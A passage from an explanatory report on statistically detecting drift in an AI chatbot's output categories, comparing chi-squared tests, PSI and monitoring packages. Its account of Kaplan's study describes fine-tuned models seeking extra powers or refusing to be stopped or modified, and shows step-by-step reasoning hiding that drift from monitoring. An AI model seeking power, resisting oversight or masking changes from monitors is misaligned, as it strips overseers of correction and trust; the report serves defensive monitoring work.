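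In the translation experiment, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the change in Llama 3's scores from adding a few worked examples to the prompt. When they replaced the model with Aya 23, which is better at translation, the test raised an alarm in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. With larger versions of both models, the worked examples improved the original model's translations almost as much as replacing it did. This made the tolerance much wider, and none of ten runs of up to 600 prompts raised an alarm. A company that sets its tolerance from a harmless change should therefore check that the tolerance is smaller than the changes it wants to detect.

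The scores in these experiments are continuous. A company could score each output as 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, but five categories would need several scores at once. Richter and colleagues describe how to extend the test to several scores but did not try this extension in an experiment. They also warn that the test is not designed to find changes that appear only on rare prompts.

### Refusals before and after fine-tuning

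Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured refusals directly. He fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He then asked the models questions on other subjects and had another language model sort the replies into categories.

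| Question set | Questions | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 35 | Refuses; complies |
| Self-interest | 30, each in six wordings | Declines extra resources or powers; seeks them; hedges |
| Oversight | 30, each in six wordings | Accepts being stopped or modified; accepts conditionally; refuses |

Kaplan counted the first category in each row as aligned and merged the others, then compared the share of aligned replies between two versions of a model. He did not use Pearson's test. The results therefore don't distinguish between types of refusal and would not show a shift from openly seeking power to hedging.

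To check for false alarms, Kaplan had each of 40 combinations of model and settings answer every question twice, then tested whether the two sets of answers differed. At the 5% level, 3 of the 120 tests gave false alarms, when about 6 would be expected. Two were for self-interest, one was for oversight and none were for harmful requests.

The sample of harmful requests was too small to detect moderate changes. In the comparisons where Kaplan reports this figure, the smallest change with an 80% chance of being detected was between 11 and 23 percentage points. With reasoning switched on, the original Qwen refused 87% of the harmful requests. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice, it refused 79%, a drop Kaplan could not distinguish from chance.

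If the original rate were known exactly, Pearson's test of refusals against all other outputs would need about 120 independent requests to detect that drop with 80% power, by the noncentral chi-squared formula. If the company had to estimate the original rate, it would need about 240 requests before the change and 240 after.

Some changes did not appear in the answers when Qwen reasoned step by step before replying. With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful answers gave aligned replies to the self-interest questions about as often as the version trained only on correct ones. With reasoning off, the gap between the two versions was 30 percentage points. Even reasoning limited to 256 tokens hid most of this gap.

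A larger monitoring sample would not have solved this, because the proportions of the replies had hardly changed while reasoning was on. If the company later shortened the chatbot's reasoning to save money, the drift could appear suddenly, long after the update that caused it. Kaplan recommends testing a model with and without reasoning.

Combining different kinds of question can also hide drift. In a preliminary run with seven kinds, fine-tuning on harmful answers lowered the overall share of aligned replies by 2.6 percentage points, which was within the noise. For the self-interest questions alone, the drop was about 18 points. Merging an output category that has changed with others that have not hides drift in the same way.

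The "no answer" category gave a strong signal without requiring any judgement about content. The original Qwen almost never used up its token limit before answering. In one experiment, it did so at least once on 30% of the questions after fine-tuning on correct advice, and on 40% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. A company could easily add "no answer" to its output categories, though an increase would show only that the model had changed, not that it had become harmful.

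Kaplan also found that the same model's results could differ by up to about 3 points between servers. With a large enough sample, Pearson's test would flag such a difference as drift, so before-and-after comparisons should use the same server where possible.

### Trying the alarm on the chatbot itself

The company could run the missing experiment before release by labeling 20 fresh samples of 1,000 outputs from the unchanged chatbot and testing each against a much larger reference sample. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, the company should expect one alarm on average, and three or more would occur about 8% of the time. Three or more alarms would therefore suggest that the actual rate is above 5%, perhaps because outputs from the same conversation are related.

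It could then make the system prompt slightly stricter, collect another 20 samples and count the alarms again. Human reviewers would have to check some of the labels to measure how far the proportions of refusal types had really moved. If there are enough trial users, the samples should come from them, because a fixed list of test prompts would leave out the variation in what people ask.

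## What monitoring software and deployment records show

A company that monitors a chatbot will probably install an existing package instead of writing its own test. Seldon's Alibi Detect, Evidently, NannyML and DataEval all offer Pearson's test for any column of categories, including the chatbot's output labels. The table gives their main settings, according to Seldon's *Chi-Squared*, Evidently, NannyML's *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods* and DataEval.

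| Package | Default threshold | Treatment of the reference | Switch for large samples | Rule for small expected counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibi Detect | p = 0.05, with a Bonferroni correction across features | Not stated | None stated | None stated |
| Evidently | p = 0.05 | Not stated | Above 1,000 reference rows, a distance with a threshold of 0.1 | None stated |
| NannyML | A p-value cut-off | As a sample | None stated | Advice against using the test with many rare categories |
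| DataEval | None; returns X² and the p-value | As exact | None stated | None stated |

NannyML's *Thresholds* says that the package ignores any threshold the user sets for the chi-squared test. For its other drift measures, it splits the reference data into chunks, calculates the measure for each chunk, and sets limits three standard deviations either side of the average. These limits have an advantage over a formula because they reflect how much the data vary from chunk to chunk. But with only a few chunks, the standard deviation is a rough estimate.

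### A false alarm in the documentation

DataEval scales the reference counts to the size of the monitoring sample, then passes the scaled counts and the monitoring counts to a function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. This applies the one-sample formula, although DataEval's documentation calls it a test of independence.

The documentation's example shows the problem with this. It draws 100 reference labels and 100 comparison labels from the same five equally likely values, so there is no drift, yet X² is 14.0 and the p-value is 0.007. As explained earlier, the one-sample formula roughly doubles X² when the two samples are the same size, so samples like these would reach 14.0 about 14% of the time, not the 0.7% implied by the p-value.

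### What happens above 1,000 outputs

Evidently replaces the chi-squared test with the Jensen–Shannon distance when there are more than 1,000 objects. If p and q are a category's proportions in the two samples and m is their average,

distance = √(½ × the sum of p × ln(p ÷ m) + ½ × the sum of q × ln(q ÷ m))

For small drifts, the square of this distance is about one eighth of X² ÷ n. A threshold of 0.1 therefore corresponds to an X² of about 0.08 × n, which is 80 for a monitoring sample of 1,000 outputs.

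If the chatbot's policy refusals doubled, the distance would be about 0.05, and if crisis referrals vanished, it would be about 0.04. Both are below the 0.1 threshold, so larger samples would make the alarm even less likely to go off. To set off the alarm, policy refusals would have to rise from 2.5% to about 9%, or to 7.5% if the software uses base-2 logarithms. A company that enlarges its reference from 1,000 outputs to 10,000, which is good practice for Pearson's test, could make its alarm far less sensitive without noticing. With 50 monitoring outputs, however, the threshold corresponds to an X² of only 4, which is the average for an unchanged chatbot.

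The switch is meant to stop large samples from setting off alarms over trivial changes. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* describes another way to do this. One of its detectors, which measures how badly a neural network reconstructs new images, counts at most 75 images towards the sample size. The same cap would be too low for Pearson's test on the chatbot, because policy refusals would have to reach about 8% before the expected X² contribution from the shift passed 9.488.

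Large samples do not raise the false-alarm rate of a chi-squared test, although they do let it detect trivial changes. NannyML's *How to detect data drift with hypothesis testing* nevertheless attributes false alarms to large samples. In its example, the shares of desktop and mobile users differ slightly between training and live data, and X² is 4.23. Tripling the live counts raises X² to 11, but it keeps the observed difference in shares fixed, whereas a difference due only to chance would tend to shrink as more data arrived. In an experiment without drift in NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, the chi-squared statistic stayed the same on average as the sample grew, while the Jensen–Shannon distance fell.

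### Rare, new and missing categories

NannyML warns that false alarms are likely when there are many rare categories, unless the sample is very large. The warning is sound when the reference is much larger than the monitoring sample, because a single rare output can then add 10 or more to X². It is less clearly right when the two samples are the same size, because sparse data made false alarms rarer in Agresti and Yang's simulations.

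For variables with many categories, NannyML suggests using the largest change in any one category's share. This measure works well when a single category jumps. In an experiment with 200 equally common categories and 7,000 observations per sample, it clearly showed a large increase in one category, while X² did not because of sampling noise in the others. The measure would do badly at detecting a loss of the chatbot's crisis referrals. Losing all of them would change their share by 0.5 percentage points, but in samples of 1,000 outputs, the share of full answers ordinarily varies with a standard deviation of 0.95 points.

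SciPy's documentation for the function that DataEval calls has a more specific warning that all observed and expected counts should typically be at least 5. The condition on observed counts would rule out the test whenever crisis referrals disappeared, however large the sample. The accuracy of the chi-squared approximation depends on the expected counts, so an observed zero is not a reason to discard the result.

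Seldon's *alibi_detect.cd.chisquare* takes its list of categories from the reference data unless the user supplies one. A company should supply the full list, including "anything else" and "no answer". Evidently and NannyML drop missing values, so without a "no answer" label, a chatbot could stop answering some requests without changing the tested proportions.

Alibi Detect can also replace the reference with the most recent outputs, which is useful after a planned update but hides slow drift. If policy refusals rose from 2.5% by 0.1 percentage points a month, they would double in 25 months. Detecting the rise by comparing each month only with the previous one would take hundreds of thousands of outputs, whereas the difference from a fixed reference would grow every month.

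### The population stability index

Many companies measure drift with the population stability index (PSI), and Ba calls it the dominant tool in industrial practice. With reference proportions p and monitoring proportions q, it is

PSI = the sum, over all categories, of (q − p) × ln(q ÷ p)

By convention, a value below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 up to 0.25 means moderate change, and 0.25 or more means a significant change that requires action.

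If q is close to p, ln(q ÷ p) is approximately (q − p) ÷ p, so each term of PSI is about (q − p)² ÷ p and n × PSI is close to X². Yurdakul and Naranjo showed in 2021 that n × PSI approaches the same chi-squared distribution as X² when nothing has changed and the reference is exact. If the reference is a sample, the two-sample scaling described earlier applies.

The conventional cut-offs ignore the sample size. With five well-filled categories and an exact reference, the cut-off of 0.10 has these approximate false-alarm rates:

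| Monitoring outputs | Equivalent X² | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 29% |
| 95 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 200 | 20 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 100 | Practically zero |

The running example's month has a PSI of 0.009, and a doubling of policy refusals would give a true PSI of only 0.018. Both values are well within the "little change" band. PSI would reach the "moderate" band only if policy refusals rose to about 9.5%.

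If a category disappears, the logarithm makes the PSI infinite. Ba notes that some users set that category's term to zero and others merge categories until none is empty. If all crisis referrals became full answers, the PSI would depend entirely on how the software handles zeros, and setting the term to zero would give about 0.00003. Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the distance above) for data with small categories because it stays finite.

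### Ba's example, recalculated

Ba illustrates the index with invented data for a bank's language model, which sorts users' prompts into five types. The reference comes from 20,000 earlier prompts, and the monitoring sample has 3,000 from one week.

| Prompt type | Expected | Observed | Term in X² | Term in PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance inquiry | 750 | 1,200 | 270.0 | 0.0705 |
| Transaction | 600 | 750 | 37.5 | 0.0112 |
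| Dispute | 600 | 510 | 13.5 | 0.0049 |
| Information | 600 | 330 | 121.5 | 0.0538 |
| Other | 450 | 210 | 128.0 | 0.0610 |
| Total | 3,000 | 3,000 | 570.5 | 0.201 |

Ba gives the PSI as 0.0611 and concludes that the conventional bands would miss an obvious change. The correct value is 0.201, which is in the "moderate" band. Dividing Ba's G statistic of 582 by 2 × 3,000 gives 0.097, which is one of the two positive parts that add up to the PSI and is already larger than 0.0611.

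Pearson's test leaves no doubt about this change. The smallest expected count is 450, and X² is sixty times the critical value.

A second example supports Ba's criticism better. The share of balance inquiries rises from 25% to 33% between two weeks with 5,000 prompts each. The PSI is only 0.036, but the two-sample X² is 90.7. A bank would probably want to know about this rise, but under the conventional PSI bands it counts as little change.

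### Refusals in deployed models

Public records that give dates, sample sizes and counts of refusals are hard to find. A well-known early example is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), who gave the same 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and counted how many each version answered directly. These models are long out of date, but the counts are still useful for trying out the test.

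| Model | Answered, March | Answered, June | Smallest expected count | Two-sample X² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21 | 5 | 13 | 11.3 | 0.0008 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3.79 | 0.052 |

GPT-4 clearly answered fewer of the questions in June than in March. GPT-3.5 answered four times as many, but its X² is just under the critical value of 3.841. The one-sample formula would treat GPT-3.5's March rate as exact, giving an expected count of 2 and an X² of 18.4, and so make a doubtful change look almost certain.

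McNemar's test suits the data better because both versions received the same questions. It requires the number of questions that switched in each direction. The totals do not include those counts, but they do limit the possible results. For GPT-4, the statistic must lie between 9.8 and 16, so the change is significant. For GPT-3.5, the exact p-value could be as low as 0.03 if six questions switched to an answer and none switched back, or as high as 0.11 if eight switched one way and two the other. A monitoring team should therefore store the result for each prompt as well as the totals.

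GPT-4's refusals also became much shorter and explained less. A chi-squared test would detect this change only if explained and unexplained refusals were separate categories.

### Monitoring at Microsoft

Large companies already monitor categories of this kind. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that monitors an AI assistant in office software with hundreds of millions of users. A language model labels each interaction on 17 dimensions, such as the user's intent and tone, and ordinary software adds four more, such as language. For privacy reasons, only the labels leave the live system, which adds them up daily.

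The system monitors what users ask, not how the assistant answers, and it measures drift by the Jensen–Shannon distance. Levit and colleagues convert the distance to a score:

score = 1 − distance ÷ average distance after shuffling one set of proportions among the categories

Scores of two thirds or more count as good, but the score works poorly when one category dominates. Shuffling the chatbot's proportions would usually move the 90% share of full answers to another category, which makes the average shuffled distance very large. A doubling of policy refusals would therefore still score above 0.9. The score also doesn't account for sample size, so it doesn't control the false-alarm rate.

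Pearson's test has a smaller role. The system uses it to decide how far to trust an apparent link between two dimensions when generating artificial requests. The system requires an average expected count of only 1, which Koehler and Larntz's simulations, described earlier, suggest is risky for very uneven proportions.

For a company choosing the reference for its alarm, the most useful result comes from Levit and colleagues, who compared Microsoft's older, hand-written test requests for Excel with real requests from 2 to 8 April 2026. The hand-written set had an overall score of 0.28, in the "bad" band, while artificial requests that matched the real mix scored about 0.9. The assistant's average accuracy was 3.71 out of 5 on the artificial requests, compared with 4.29 on the hand-written set.

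If the chatbot's reference came from such a hand-written set, the alarm would probably go off as soon as real users arrived, even though the model had not changed. The company could measure a second reference in the first weeks after release. It would reflect real requests, but it would also include any fault already present at launch, so that fault would not set off the alarm.

Levit and colleagues do not publish daily category counts, so nobody outside Microsoft can apply Pearson's test to them. They do report a trial in which they turned 450 sets of labels into requests and had the program label those requests again. The process failed for 31 sets before they revised the categories and instructions, and for 2 afterwards. The two-sample X² is 26.5 on one degree of freedom, with a smallest expected count of 16.5. A company that edits its category definitions should expect a similar jump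 and relabel its reference outputs.

### A drift test that counted the wrong thing

In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed about 190,000 observations from five audits that repeatedly asked language models to recommend brands. The method includes drift checks with the PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

A correction to the paper reports two faults in the first version. In one audit, the field that the drift test read counted how often the word "Research" appeared in each answer, rather than counting brands. Some other results came from synthetic data, because a later step in the analysis program had overwritten the real files. The second version recalculates these results from the real data.

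Neither fault would necessarily produce a suspicious p-value. A field unrelated to the outputs of interest can stay stable while they change. Before trusting a month without alarms, someone at the company should read a few outputs from each category and check them against the test's counts.

### Dating and explaining a change

Chen and colleagues compared versions with known dates, so they knew that OpenAI had replaced the model, but they could not tell which part of the update had changed the refusals. A company that uses another firm's model may not even know that something has changed. Żatuchin points out that a provider can change its safety filters, the model's numerical precision or the way it routes requests without changing the version name.

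The date of an alarm is a poor guide to when the outputs changed. The proportions may have shifted at any time since the reference data were collected, and the test may have missed the shift in an earlier sample by chance. The company can narrow down the date by comparing dated outputs with its record of edits to prompts, filters and label definitions. An alarm that follows such an edit is a reason to test the edit separately, but it doesn't prove that the edit caused the shift.

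Identifying which categories changed takes more data than detecting a change. In a simulation by Ba, drift was concentrated in two of five categories. A rule based on each category's contribution to G identified exactly those two in 61% of trials with 500 outputs in each sample, 83% with 1,000 and 98% with 5,000.

Records also leave out changes that nobody noticed. Suppose the chatbot's crisis referrals halved and stayed there. With 1,000 outputs a month, the full test would have about a 12% chance of raising an alarm each month according to the noncentral formula, and the true chance is probably lower. The company would have at least a one in five chance of going a year without an alarm. If it kept the outputs, it could later combine all 12,000 and test crisis referrals on their own, which would almost certainly reveal the drop.
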